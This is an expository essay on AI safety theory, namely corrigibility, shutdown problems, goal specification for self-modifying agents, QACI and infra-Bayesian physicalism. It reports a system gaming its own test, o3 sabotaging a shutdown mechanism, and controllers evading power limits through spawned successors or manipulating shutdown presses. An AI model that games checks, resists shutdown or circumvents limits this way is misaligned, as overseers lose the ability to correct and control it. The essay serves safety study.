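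Successors can also pass a test by changing it. In one experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine was supposed to reduce false reports of having used a tool. One version removed the markers used to detect these reports and got a perfect score without fixing the problem. Requiring a proof that a rewrite raises the measured score wouldn't have prevented this either, since the rewrite did raise it.

Models now also help to train other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe AI agents that propose training methods and data to make models safer. The agents worked on ten kinds of failure, such as deception and excessive agreement with users, and their strongest methods reduced these failures significantly while largely preserving general ability. Success was measured by scores on public benchmarks for safety, which the agents were trying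 to improve. This is useful evidence, but benchmarks that the agents hadn't optimized for would better show how a retrained model behaves elsewhere.

Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes Anthropic's system card for its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which refers to "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". System cards report what a developer found when it tested a model. Some developers also write safety cases, which argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can combine test results with proofs about parts of the code, and with limits on what the system can do if the other evidence is wrong. Unlike a tiling theorem, a safety case usually covers one system in one setting, so if that system builds another, someone has to make a new case.

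### What better theorem provers change

AI systems can now find long, difficult proofs and write them in languages that let a computer check every step. This removes much of the practical difficulty of the Gödel machine for changes that concern only code. A controller could use such a system to prove that a new routine always gives the same output as the old one, or that no part of the successor ever writes to the goal file. The controller wouldn't have to trust the system, because a small program can check the proof. Weaver's machine can likewise check its assistant's proofs line by line easily, unless they are too long to write out.

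Löb's theorem is about which proofs exist, not how hard they are to find, so a better prover doesn't weaken it. If T is consistent, no search will find a proof in T that T is consistent. A stronger system may contain such a proof, but then a successor that acts on proofs in the stronger system needs its own justification.

Proofs about the greenhouse itself also need axioms about the weather, the glass and the hardware. Only measurements can show whether these axioms are true, since a prover just works out what follows from them. The controller could therefore have a valid proof that its successor will keep the temperature above zero, and the tomatoes could still freeze because the designers overestimated the heater's power.

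## What if the goal definition does not foresee what the program becomes?

A proof about a successor is only as useful as the goal definition it refers to. The greenhouse's definition scores only the air temperature, but the designers may also want limits on the controller itself, such as "the controller uses at most 50 watts" or "the designers can switch the controller off". They write these limits with one program on one computer in mind. If the controller later copies itself or builds a successor, the limits may no longer apply to whatever is running the greenhouse.

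### Which program is "the controller"?

To enforce the 50-watt limit, the designers need a rule that picks out the controller from everything else in the world. Four obvious rules each fail after an ordinary change:

| The limit applies to | Change | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The process named "controller" | Copying | The controller starts a copy named "forecaster". Each draws 45 watts, so together they draw 90 without breaking the limit. |
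| The program at a certain memory address | Splitting | The controller moves its weather simulation to another address. The limit now covers only a small routine that switches the vent. |
| The exact code that the designers installed | Rewriting | An update corrects a spelling mistake in a comment. No program matches the original code any more, so the limit covers nothing. |
| Whatever program operates the vent and the heater | Merging | An engineer combines the controller with the irrigation program. Each drew 30 watts, so the new program breaks the limit although neither part does anything new. |

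The designers could allow small edits to the code, but enough small edits can replace every line. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, compares this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks wear out and get replaced one at a time. The designers could instead count everything that descends from the original program. That would include the forecaster, but it might also include an irrigation program that an engineer wrote after reading the controller's code.

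Copying and splitting can also happen by accident. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes an agent that moves to another computer without deleting the original, and an agent whose parts all hold the same code and lose contact. In both cases, one agent becomes two. Whether each then cares about the other depends on whether its goal refers to all agents of its type or only to the one running on its own hardware.

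*How to Count AIs* proposes counting agents by their goals, so that programs working together towards the same ends are one agent. This would put the controller and the forecaster under one limit. Goals also matter for shutdown, because stopping one copy of a program does little to frustrate a goal that concerns only the temperature, but completely defeats the goal of being the one that controls it. But goals are hard to observe, and the paper acknowledges that two programs can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

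Some evidence suggests that wording affects how models respond to shutdown. *How to Count AIs* describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. The paper infers that some models care about their copies, which is possible, but the new wording could also have changed how the models understood the task.

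### Why a limit on the program makes a successor attractive

A program that maximizes its score can exploit a gap in its goal definition without any wish to do so. Suppose the controller can get 84 good hours on 50 watts and 91 on 250 watts, and the goal definition gives a score of 0 if the controller exceeds 50 watts. The controller can install a forecaster on a spare computer in a shed outside. The forecaster uses 200 watts and brings the total to 90 good hours, after accounting for setup.

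The controller's options therefore score 84 for staying within the limit, 0 for breaking it and 90 for building the forecaster, so it builds the forecaster. A larger penalty wouldn't change this, because the penalty never applies to the forecaster. If obeying a limit lowers the program's score by L points and getting around it lowers the score by c, the program gets around it whenever c is less than L. Here L is 7 and c is 1. A stricter limit makes L larger, so more ways of avoiding it become worthwhile.

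A program that is part of its world has no natural reason to treat a successor's work differently from its own. Demski and Garrabrant point out that even the program's future self is just another part of the environment.

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes the same problem for impact penalties, which are meant to stop an agent from changing the world too much. Some of these penalties measure how much each action changes the agent's own power to achieve various goals, compared with doing nothing at that step. After building a subagent, the agent can do nothing from then on and incur no further penalty, while the subagent pursues the original goal without limit.

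The designers could add a rule against building forecasters, then another against paying someone else to build them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue against relying on such additions in *Corrigibility*. If an agent would benefit from deceiving its programmers, for example, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to search for methods that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. It would be better to remove the incentive to deceive, so that the agent never runs the search.

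### Shutdown goals that do not carry over

Soares and colleagues tried to remove the incentive in a simple case. An agent acts once, the programmers then press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has a normal goal U_N and a shutdown goal U_S, which gives a high score for shutting down safely. One requirement is that the agent build successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.

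Suppose the controller is writing software for motorized roof panels. If nobody presses the button, panels that stop on command give 89 good hours and panels that ignore the command give 90. If someone presses it, U_S is 100 if the panels stop and 0 if they don't.

The simplest combined goal uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if someone does. With a 10% chance of a press, obedient panels are worth 0.9 × 89 + 0.1 × 100 = 90.1 and disobedient ones are worth 0.9 × 90 = 81, so the controller builds obedient panels, as the designers want. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the hope that an agent whose goal includes shutdown will preserve the shutdown function in itself and its successors. But the controller also prefers the 100 points for being shut down to the 89 for carrying on, so it has a reason to alarm the designers into pressing the button. If a safe shutdown were worth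 only 50, the controller would have a reason to stop them from pressing it.

Utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, removes both motives by adding a correction to the shutdown score:

```
U = U_N              if nobody presses the button
U = U_S + f(a)       if someone presses it

f(a) = E(U_N | not pressed, a) − E(U_S | pressed, a)
```

Here a is the agent's first action. The correction makes the expected score the same whether or not someone presses the button:

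| Panels | Score if not pressed | U_S if pressed | Correction f | Score if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on command | 89 | 100 | −11 | 89 |
| Ignore the command | 90 | 0 | +90 | 90 |

The controller no longer gains just by changing the chance of a press, but it now prefers the disobedient panels. The correction compensates it for the 100 points it loses in a shutdown. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not give up any utility under U_N to make its successors obey shutdown commands, however harmful their disobedience would be.

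Part of the difficulty is that the requirements conflict. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximizer until someone presses the button can't also spend effort preparing for a press. Soares and colleagues ask how much effort it should spend, and note that "at all costs" is a bad answer, because the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. It is also unclear what shutting down means for an agent that controls heavy machinery, since stopping everything at once could injure people nearby.

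*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) studies the narrower problem of designing agents that don't try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. It sets aside whether agents preserve safety measures, which makes the problem more tractable but leaves open what happens to the panels.

### Corrigibility that successors inherit

Hudson, whose method makes agents accept updates to their goals, extends it to the agents they create. A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents that it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. To produce such a goal, Hudson first penalizes every action that creates an agent without one, using a penalty larger than the difference between the best and worst possible scores. Hudson then applies the method's usual transformation, except that the agent can now also refuse updates to its successors.

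In the greenhouse, scores run from 0 to 100, so a penalty of 101 is enough. With the same bonus of 0.1 for accepting updates as before, the controller compares:

| Action, accepting updates | Original score | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 84 | 84.1 |
| Build a forecaster that accepts updates | 90 | 90.1 |
| Build a forecaster that ignores updates | 91 | −9.9 |

The controller builds the forecaster that accepts updates. Hudson proves that the transformed goal is recursively corrigible and that, before the first update request, the transformation reduces performance only by whatever the agent loses by avoiding the forbidden successors.

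The definition of recursive corrigibility refers to itself, which causes a small problem if the chain of successors never ends. If every controller accepts updates and builds the next one, the definition is consistent with all of them being recursively corrigible, but also with none of them being so. Adding the condition that no agent in the chain is incorrigible would resolve this.

A larger problem is that the proof assumes a known list of actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson leaves open which actions create an agent, and suggests that in the short term the list could consist of training neural networks on incorrigible goals. That list would leave out a controller writing an ordinary script to run the vent, or persuading a gardener to install one. The designers therefore have to specify what counts as a new agent, even though they no longer have to specify which program is the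 controller.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) makes creating a new agent an explicit action called "spawn". The agent has five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Every agent it spawns inherits all five. Nayebi proves a bound on the probability that the agent violates the safety goals, even if it has learned them with small errors.

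But the theorem's conditions are restrictive. It requires the smallest safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the largest possible reward per step. That margin is at most α₄, the weight of the fourth goal, and M is more than 4α₄, so the requirement can be met only if γ is below 1/9. Each step must then count for less than a ninth as much as the one before, so the theorem doesn't cover a greenhouse controller that values all hundred hours equally.

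Nayebi also considers agents altered so that they no longer have the five goals. No procedure can decide, for every such agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any program P, one can build an agent that disables its off switch if P stops and otherwise does nothing. A procedure that could always decide whether such an agent misbehaves could also decide whether P stops, which Turing proved impossible. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but an agent that behaves well for a thousand steps may still misbehave on the next.

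### When the world model no longer contains the goal

A definition can also lose its meaning when the program's world model changes, even if the program's code and the world stay the same. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, the goal no longer specifies how to score a state. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because an ontology is an account of what exists.

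De Blanc's solution is to translate each state x of the new model into a probability distribution φ over states y of the old one, then average the old scores:

```
U′(x) = Σ φ(y | x) · U(y)   over all old states y
```

To find φ, the method also looks for a map in the other direction and chooses the pair that best lets each model simulate the other. To test a pair, it translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back. The closer the result is to the new model's prediction, the better the pair. The method compares predicted sensor readings in the same way.

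In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. A computer search found the translation in the second row of this table. The last row applies that translation to a different goal, in which each old place is worth its number.

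| Place in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching place in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |
| Score for standing at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score if each old place is worth its number | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |

The result is sensible, but the method doesn't always determine a score. De Blanc's search found several maps that no small change could improve, and the one in the table was the best of ten runs. Two maps can also fit equally well. Suppose the tomatoes are in either the north bed or the south bed, and nothing the controller can do or measure depends on which. Then a map that swaps the two possibilities fits as well as one that doesn't. If the goal gives more points for tomatoes in the north bed, the translated goal could give those points for tomatoes in the south bed instead.

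The new model may also include distinctions that the old one lacked. If the controller learns that the air near the roof is warmer than the air near the plants, the old goal doesn't specify which should be between 18 and 22 °C. The method will average the old scores anyway, and the result may not be what the designers want. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, so it can't translate the goal for a successor with a new kind of thermometer.

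A goal defined on the agent's observations would avoid the crisis, but a controller could then meet its goal by writing 20 °C in its log. People usually cope better when their understanding of the world changes. A gardener who studies chemistry still wants ripe tomatoes. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that human values survive changes in our understanding of physics because they belong to high-level models of things like tables and chairs. This helps only as long as those models survive.

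The same crisis can affect the program's concept of itself. Suppose the old model contains one controller, which is either on or off, and the designers want it to be off after they press the button. The controller then learns that it is two processes on two computers. One operates the vent and heater, and the other makes forecasts and can restart the first. If only the forecaster is running, the vent and heater don't respond, so this state is more like "off" than "on" in the old model. De Blanc's method could therefore count the controller as off while the forecaster is still running and can restart the other process.

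Demski and Garrabrant describe how such an agent's beliefs might be structured. The agent would know about itself from introspection, have hypotheses about the physical world, and connect the two with a "bridging hypothesis". In the greenhouse, the bridging hypothesis might be that "I" refers to the process on the first computer. When the controller learns about the second computer, it has to revise this hypothesis, and the meaning of any goal that mentions the controller may change too.

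### Effects outside the official outputs

The designers could avoid referring to the whole program by listing what it may do. For example, they could allow the controller to open the vent by day and forbid it to use the heater at night. But a running program affects the world in ways that don't appear on a list of actions:

- **Heat:** On a cold night, the controller leaves the heater off and warms the air with hours of pointless arithmetic.
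- **Timing:** The gardeners come to check the greenhouse whenever the status page loads slowly. The controller delays the page when it wants them to close the door.
- **Memory:** The controller fills the disk with old forecasts, so a new goal file no longer fits.

None of these requires a forbidden action. If the goal definition scores only the listed actions, a controller that does all three gets the same score as one that does none.

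An optimizer can find such effects without understanding them. Soares and colleagues recount an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. A genetic algorithm varies a set of designs at random and keeps those that score best. One design produced the right output by using the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers, an input that nobody had listed.

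### Does scoring whole histories solve the problem?

The goal definition could score the whole history of the world, as the greenhouse's does, since that history includes the forecaster in the shed, the heat from the arithmetic and the full disk. This solves the problem of unlisted effects for a goal about air temperature. The designers could also write broader limits, such as one on the whole site's electricity use instead of 50 watts for the controller. That limit would cover copies, merged programs and the computer in the shed without having to identify them, but the controller could still rent a computer elsewhere.

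However, a rule that scores every history can still score some of them wrongly. If the designers forgot to mention rented computers, a history with 90 good hours and a forecaster running in a distant data centre still scores 90.

The rule also has to identify the things it evaluates in the history. A complete record of the greenhouse might list the position of every particle, with no label for "air" or "controller". As with Hibbard's agents, the goal has to match something in a learned model, and the match can fail in all the ways described above. Even Orseau and Ring's formula scores the history of one particular tape, so someone has to specify which tape holds the agent.

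A limit such as "the designers can switch the controller off" concerns what would happen if they tried, rather than what happens in a history. If nobody presses the button during the hundred hours, the temperature record is the same whether or not the button works. The full state of the world includes the wiring and the code, so a scoring rule could use the state at each hour to calculate what a press would have done. But that rule would need to specify who presses the button, how long the controller has to stop, and which programs must stop with it.

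## Can the goal be defined so that self-reference does no harm?

A limit on "the controller" fails when the controller copies itself or builds something new, and adding clauses tends to leave new gaps. The designers could instead choose a goal that doesn't refer to the program, or one so narrow or brief that self-modification is rarely worthwhile. They could also define the score as whatever thoughtful people would decide after unlimited reflection, or score the computations that the world runs, which include the program itself.

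### Goals that leave the program out

The greenhouse's original goal definition counts good hours and already leaves out the program's code, the goal file and the computer. The realistic controller still protected its goal file, because editing the file would have cut the good hours from 90 to 40.

Other goals of this kind give the controller a similar incentive, because its later actions depend on its code. The controller is indifferent to its code only if the code doesn't affect the score.

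Leaving the program out of the goal still has advantages. If a thermostat would produce just as many good hours, the controller has no reason to prefer its own survival. The designers also don't have to define "the controller", a task that caused most of the trouble with the 50-watt limit.

Limiting the goal to a narrow subject doesn't remove the motive either. Suppose a program's only goal is to find a factor of a very large number. More processors would improve its chances, and so would preventing anyone from switching it off. Leake makes this point in *An Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* about an AI that cares only about answering a mathematical question. It would take over the world for computing power if it could, and it might destroy itself in the process because it doesn't understand that it is part of that world. Leake's remedy is to confine the AI so that its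 answer is its only meaningful effect on the world, which means the safety of the narrow goal depends on the confinement.

A short time limit changes the program's incentives more. Suppose an update takes the controller offline for 10 minutes, during which the air is out of range, and then keeps the air in range for 2 more minutes in each of the next 99 hours. The update loses 10 minutes in range and gains 198. A controller that scores only the current hour counts the loss but none of the gain, so it rejects the update. In general, a change that loses c minutes now and gains g minutes in each later hour is worthwhile only if the score includes more than c/g later hours, which in this example means more than five.

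A short horizon therefore discourages actions that take a long time to help, such as collecting equipment or protecting the goal file against next week's update, but it doesn't discourage changes that help immediately. If a safety check delays the vent by three minutes, the controller can gain those minutes this hour by deleting the check. The controller also has no reason to avoid damage that comes after the horizon, so it might leave the vent jammed open on a cold evening.

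The time limit has to apply to the score, not just to how long the program runs. Leake describes a "one-shot AI" that outputs a single action, such as a command for a computer to execute, and then halts, so it never has to update its beliefs or plan a second action. But Leake expects that action to build and launch a better AI that could improve itself and preserve its goal. If the score includes long-term consequences, a program that runs only once can still have unlimited effects.

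### Defining the goal as the result of reflection

A narrow goal doesn't help designers who want a program to pursue everything they care about but can't write it all down. They could instead specify a way to find out what is good, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "indirect normativity." Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simple version, in which the utility of a world is how good a person would judge it to be after idealized reflection.

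Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tries to define such a process precisely. The construction works roughly like this:

1. Researchers record detailed data about a person's brain. The definition specifies a search for a simple mathematical model, H, that explains the data.
2. It also specifies T, an idealized computer with unlimited time and memory.
3. The hypothetical person H uses T. They can create a pleasant place to live, add colleagues by simulating other people, and think for as long as they need.
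4. The process eventually outputs a number. The AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

No real computer has to run this process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰", which is easy to define but hard to compute.

The AI can try to increase a number that mathematics already fixes, because the hypothetical people can simulate the AI and the world it acts in, then choose the number according to what they see. In a discussion with readers in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano suggests that these people could even watch the AI reasoning about them. The AI influences the number in the same way that a UDT agent influences an accurate prediction of its behaviour.

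T must also handle calculations that never finish. A time limit of a million years would prevent the person from accidentally hanging the computer, but they may eventually need to run a longer calculation. Christiano concludes that a complete safety net would run into problems of self-reference. One reader suggested keeping the limit and giving T a halting oracle, though this would make the goal harder for the AI to reason about.

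Christiano didn't consider the proposal an adequate solution. Its main achievement was to make the goal precise enough for people to raise specific objections. As far as he knew, it was also the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

### Acting on a goal that the program cannot compute

An AI with this goal is logically uncertain about what it is trying to do. Suppose the greenhouse's goal is to satisfy the head gardener's considered judgement, and the planner assigns a probability of 0.6 to that judgement favouring 18–22 °C and 0.4 to it favouring 22–26 °C. The planner can keep the air in either range for 90 hours, but the hours count only if the range is right. Choosing the first range now gives an expected 0.6 × 90 = 54 useful hours. If ten hours of computing would settle the question and leave 80 useful hours,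 it is better to compute first.

If the question were much harder, the AI might want far more computing power. One reader defended the plan on the grounds that the AI only has to reason about the process's likely result, not run it. Another answered that this is true in principle, but in practice the AI might still "eat the universe" to get enough computing power. Christiano's case for the plan relies on the AI having well-founded beliefs about a goal it can't compute. People can be fairly confident that the process would disapprove of torture without running it, and an AI that can follow the same reasoning can avoid torture.

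A critic challenged this argument using a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from data but practically impossible to reverse. In the critic's example, the designers give the AI only a hash of the brain data, and the definition begins with an unlimited search for the data that produced the hash. The goal is mathematically the same, and people can still expect it to count torture as bad. But the AI can't reach that conclusion from the definition alone, because it can't recover the data.

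Christiano answered that the AI could use people's knowledge of each other, perhaps by asking them. The critic wondered what it would ask, given that nobody knows how to define "torture" formally. The objection shows that a precise definition isn't enough to make a goal understandable, but the AI might still learn about the goal from other evidence, including where the definition came from. Christiano acknowledged that this step, drawing conclusions about mathematics from observations of the world, was doubtful.

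### When the people in the definition can simulate the program

The hypothetical people may also change their decisions in response to the AI. Suppose the hypothetical head gardener is choosing between a strict scoring rule, which lets the planner score 80, and a lenient one, which lets it score 95. She simulates the planner under the strict rule and will choose the lenient one if the simulated planner refuses to work.

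A planner that works under either rule gets 80, while one that would refuse to work under the strict rule gets 95. A planner that chooses its policy as UDT does may therefore adopt the policy of refusing, and so influence the definition of its own goal without ever sending the gardener a message.

One reader of *Formalizing value extrapolation* considered this kind of influence a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. Another replied that the hypothetical people should take no input from the AI and should not run it while deciding on the goal. They would then face the same danger as anyone else who might run an unsafe AI. On this view, the AI should be able to affect how well its actions score, but not the people who decide how to score them. In the example, the gardener could settle the rule before simulating the planner.

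This seems to be the right order, but the definition can't force people with an unlimited computer to follow it. They might also decide that simulating the AI early is safe once they understand it better. In *An argument against indirect normativity*, a commenter discusses the related danger that a distant agent could gain control of an AI through blackmail. The commenter accepts that an AI without suitable defences could be controlled this way, but points out that the danger isn't specific to indirect normativity.

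The hypothetical people might also stop sharing the designers' interests. Christiano notes that someone with an infinitely powerful computer would soon realize they were hypothetical, and might then care more about other hypothetical people. If they were selfish, they could tell the AI to serve them instead of its designers. Readers also worried that the first person might get absorbed in endless entertainment or fail to organize the simulated colleagues. Christiano expected a comfortable environment and a community to help, but the first person would have to create both.

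Even a model of one person may also describe the world around that person. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, points out that if the universe has a short description, the best formal specification of someone's behaviour may consist mostly of that description. In the greenhouse, a short program for physics plus directions for finding the head gardener might be simpler than a separate model of her brain. A model built this way would also contain the planner, and it might describe another agent that is simulating her, if that agent has enough resources.

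### A question in the past

Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) tries to avoid modelling a person's brain directly. It refers to a real event in the past and asks what would have happened if one file had been different. The plan has five steps:

1. Before anyone launches the AI, a computer generates a large file of random data, called the question.
2. A person reads the file and has a fixed period, perhaps a week, to write an answer file. In the real world, the question is just noise.
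3. The AI's goal refers to what the person would have answered if the file had instead contained a request for a good way to score actions.
4. In that hypothetical case, the person can return a scoring rule or ask for another interval with a new question. They can use the new question to pass notes to themselves.
5. Once a chain of intervals produces a final rule, the AI looks for an action that scores well under it.

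The person effectively gets far more than a week to think. They could arrange many intervals in a network, so that if a truck hit them in one, the others could continue. They could also include mathematical expressions in their answers and see the values of those expressions in later intervals, even if no real computer could calculate them.

An AI that asks its user what to do has a reason to manipulate the answer. In QACI, the interval ends before the AI starts, and the first hypothetical question is a fixed text that the AI doesn't write, so nothing the AI does after launch can change the person who answers. Leake argues that this needn't lock in that person's current opinions, because a sensible person would ask for a future in which people can keep revising their values.

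### How the goal finds the file

The definition still has to locate the question file in a mathematical description of the whole universe. *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* (Leake and Persson) does this with pairs of programs, f and g, where f separates the file from the rest of the world and g puts the world back together with a different file.

Suppose the whole world is the line "air 21, file 0110, vent shut". Then f returns the file, 0110, and the remainder, "air 21, file …, vent shut". Given 1001 and the same remainder, g returns "air 21, file 1001, vent shut". Applying f to this new world must return 1001 and the same remainder, and this must hold for every possible file of the same length.

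Many pairs of programs could meet this condition, so the definition gives more weight to simple and fast ones. It also favours changed worlds whose past resembles the original past. A four-bit file would appear in many places, but a random file of several gigabytes is very unlikely to occur elsewhere by chance. To make it less likely to pick up an unrelated file, the definition looks for an answer soon after the question and requires a signature, a code calculated from the question and the answer.

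The resulting goal can be simplified to

```
Score(a) = Σ P(L) · P(u | L) · u(a)   over all locations L and scoring rules u
```

A location L specifies a possible universe and where the question is in it. P(L) is the weight of L, P(u | L) is the weight of each rule u that the person at L might return, and u(a) is the score that u gives to action a.

This average can tolerate some mistakes. Suppose the correct locations give action A a score of 0.9 and action B a score of 0.2, and 30% of the weight falls on random files that give both actions 0.5. The averages are 0.78 for A and 0.29 for B, so the AI still chooses A. But if an adversary controls the wrong locations and gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1, the AI chooses B once those locations have more than about 41% of the weight.

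Leake worries about this kind of attack. A powerful AI elsewhere in the universe could create copies of the file and attach answers that serve its own goals. Leake and Persson suggest replacing the average with a bargaining rule that limits how much scoring rules can gain by threatening each other, but they haven't settled on a specific rule.

### The program can return inside the interval

In QACI, the real AI comes after the real answer, but the hypothetical person might build an AI during the interval. A request to design a good goal could easily lead them to write and test an AI. If they launched an unsafe one, it could write the answer in their place. Leake lists making the interval resistant to this as an open problem.

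Taking the first answer after the question gives some protection against AIs that appear later, but not against one that takes control before the person finishes writing. A shorter interval would leave less time to build an AI, but also less time to think. The person could spread the thinking over more intervals, but each would still carry some risk.

QACI also leaves the AI uncertain about its own goal. The formal definition assumes that every calculation has a definite result, which the AI has to estimate. Leake argues that this isn't hopeless, because people can guess what someone is probably thinking about without simulating the history of the universe. An AI could make similar guesses and ask people for help.

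But Leake wants the AI confined while it makes these guesses and until it returns its single action, because its goal covers only how well that action scores. An AI that can ask people questions has another way to affect the world, so the argument that it can get enough information conflicts with the argument that confinement makes it safe.

A reader of Leake's dialogue objected that the plan probably needs a highly superintelligent AI to work at all, and that increasing an AI's abilities gradually would be safer. Orthogonal, the organization behind QACI, divides the work into building a formal goal, which QACI addresses, and designing an AI that pursues it. QACI's mathematics assumes an AI that can take a scoring rule and find a good action. It also assumes that some other parts exist, such as the function used for signatures.

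### Scoring the computations that the world runs

QACI connects a mathematical goal to the physical world by searching for a file. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy published in 2021, makes the connection between mathematics and physics part of the agent's beliefs. Its goals score which computations the world runs, including the agent's own code, and what they output.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of one, and the agent judges each policy by its worst expected score over the set. Suppose the greenhouse's designers know only that the chance of a hot spell is between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.3, the worst case for both programs, the thermostat's expected score is 81 and the planner's is 75.5, so the designers choose the thermostat. This approach suits a program smaller than its world, because a hypothesis can describe how the glass loses heat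 and leave other details open.

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, each hypothesis covers physics and mathematics together. For example, it might specify that a lamp is on exactly when a program r outputs 1. The agent can believe this without knowing what r outputs. Wyeth notes that, unlike research on UDT, infra-Bayesianism does not assign probabilities to computations whose results are uncertain.

The bridge transform takes such a hypothesis and works out which computations the world must be running. It imagines changing a program's output while keeping the physical world the same. Suppose the lamp is on and r outputs 1:

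| Hypothesis | Could r output 0 with the lamp still on? | Must the world run r? |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp is on exactly when r outputs 1 | No | Yes |
| The lamp is always on | Yes | No |

Under the first hypothesis, the lamp's state reveals r's output, so the world must have computed that output somehow. Under the second, the lamp would be the same regardless of r's output.

The formal version uses α, the set of outputs that the world's computations leave open. If the world runs r and gets 1, α contains only 1. If it doesn't run r, α contains both 0 and 1. The transform allows an α only if replacing the actual output with any other output in α still gives a combination that the hypothesis permits. When the lamp depends on r, α can't contain 0, because the lamp would have to be off if r output 0.

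The agent's hypotheses must allow for different outputs of the programs it cares about, including its own program. If the hypothesis already fixed r's output at 1, an output of 0 would be impossible whatever the lamp did. The transform would then treat the world as running r even if nothing physical depended on r's output.

The agent locates itself by its source code. Roughly, it considers what would happen if its code implemented each possible policy, and looks for worlds that run this code on the inputs it has received. It doesn't need to assume separately that "I" refers to the process on a particular computer. If the same code runs in the greenhouse and the shed, the agent's choice of policy applies to both copies. An anvil that stops one copy changes which computations the world runs, so the agent can represent the damage.

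The approach may also help with ontological crises. If a new physical theory describes the same computations differently, a goal about computations can stay the same. But the designers have to express what they value in terms of computations. This may be natural for someone who thinks that minds are computations, but it isn't clear which computation corresponds to a ripe tomato.

### Why more computation can never be worse

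A serious limitation of the bridge transform is that it can show that the world must run a program, but not that the world doesn't run it. In the example where the lamp is always on, the transform also allows α to contain only 1, which means that the world runs r. A smaller α is easier to allow because there are fewer replacement outputs to check.

The agent plans for the worst case. Suppose its goal gives 10 points for running a simulation of a contented gardener. In the worst case, the world doesn't run the simulation unless something physical depends on it, so the agent has a reason to run it. If the goal instead takes away 10 points for simulating a miserable gardener, the worst case is that the simulation is already running somewhere. The agent then expects −10 whatever it does, so it has no reason to prevent the simulation.

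Kosoy's 2021 version therefore imposes monotonicity, meaning that running additional computations can never lower the score. Designers can give 10 points for a contented gardener and 0 for a miserable one, so the agent may try to improve a gardener's life. But it can't treat a miserable life as worse than no life.

The monotonicity condition also makes it hard to write a goal that includes shutdown. A rule that takes away points if any copy of the controller runs after the designers press the shutdown button would violate the condition. So would a penalty for launching an unsafe successor, if that successor is defined as a computation. These are among the goals that designers of an embedded program would most want to express. In 2025, Marcus Ogren proposed a non-monotonic version of the theory that aims to remove the restriction.

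Wyeth wrote in 2025 that infra-Bayesianism looked more promising the more he studied it, because its researchers try to develop algorithms with provably good properties. He also suspected that we might not learn much from such algorithms about a superintelligence that had found better ones, unless researchers developed the theory far enough to build the superintelligence themselves.

### What each approach requires

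The approaches put the difficulty in different places:

| Approach | What designers must provide | Main remaining problem | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow or short-term goals | A limited score and control over side effects | Self-modification that pays off within the limit | Usable in ordinary programs |
| Goals defined by reflection | A reliable hypothetical process and an AI that can estimate its result | The process may include unsafe AIs or be hard to locate | Formal proposals with parts missing |
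| Goals about computations | A description of their values as computations | Monotonicity in the 2021 version, and learning useful hypotheses | Definitions and theorems, but no practical agent |

For the greenhouse, the designers could now use only a short-term goal with strict limits on the computer's access, because neither of the other approaches gives them a program to install. This option would miss some useful improvements, but they could test how the controller behaves within the hour that the goal covers.

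The approaches can also be combined. Kosoy's Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA) uses infra-Bayesian physicalism to help an AI find the person who launched it. As Leake describes the proposal, the AI first locates itself, then looks for an agent that had a large causal influence on it. The AI checks that this "precursor" is the intended person, works out that person's utility function and tries to maximize that function. Leake designed QACI partly because such a search might select a nearby fly or evolution instead. QACI uses a random file, which is easier to identify, but the person who reads the file must then work out a goal that PreDCA would try to infer directly.
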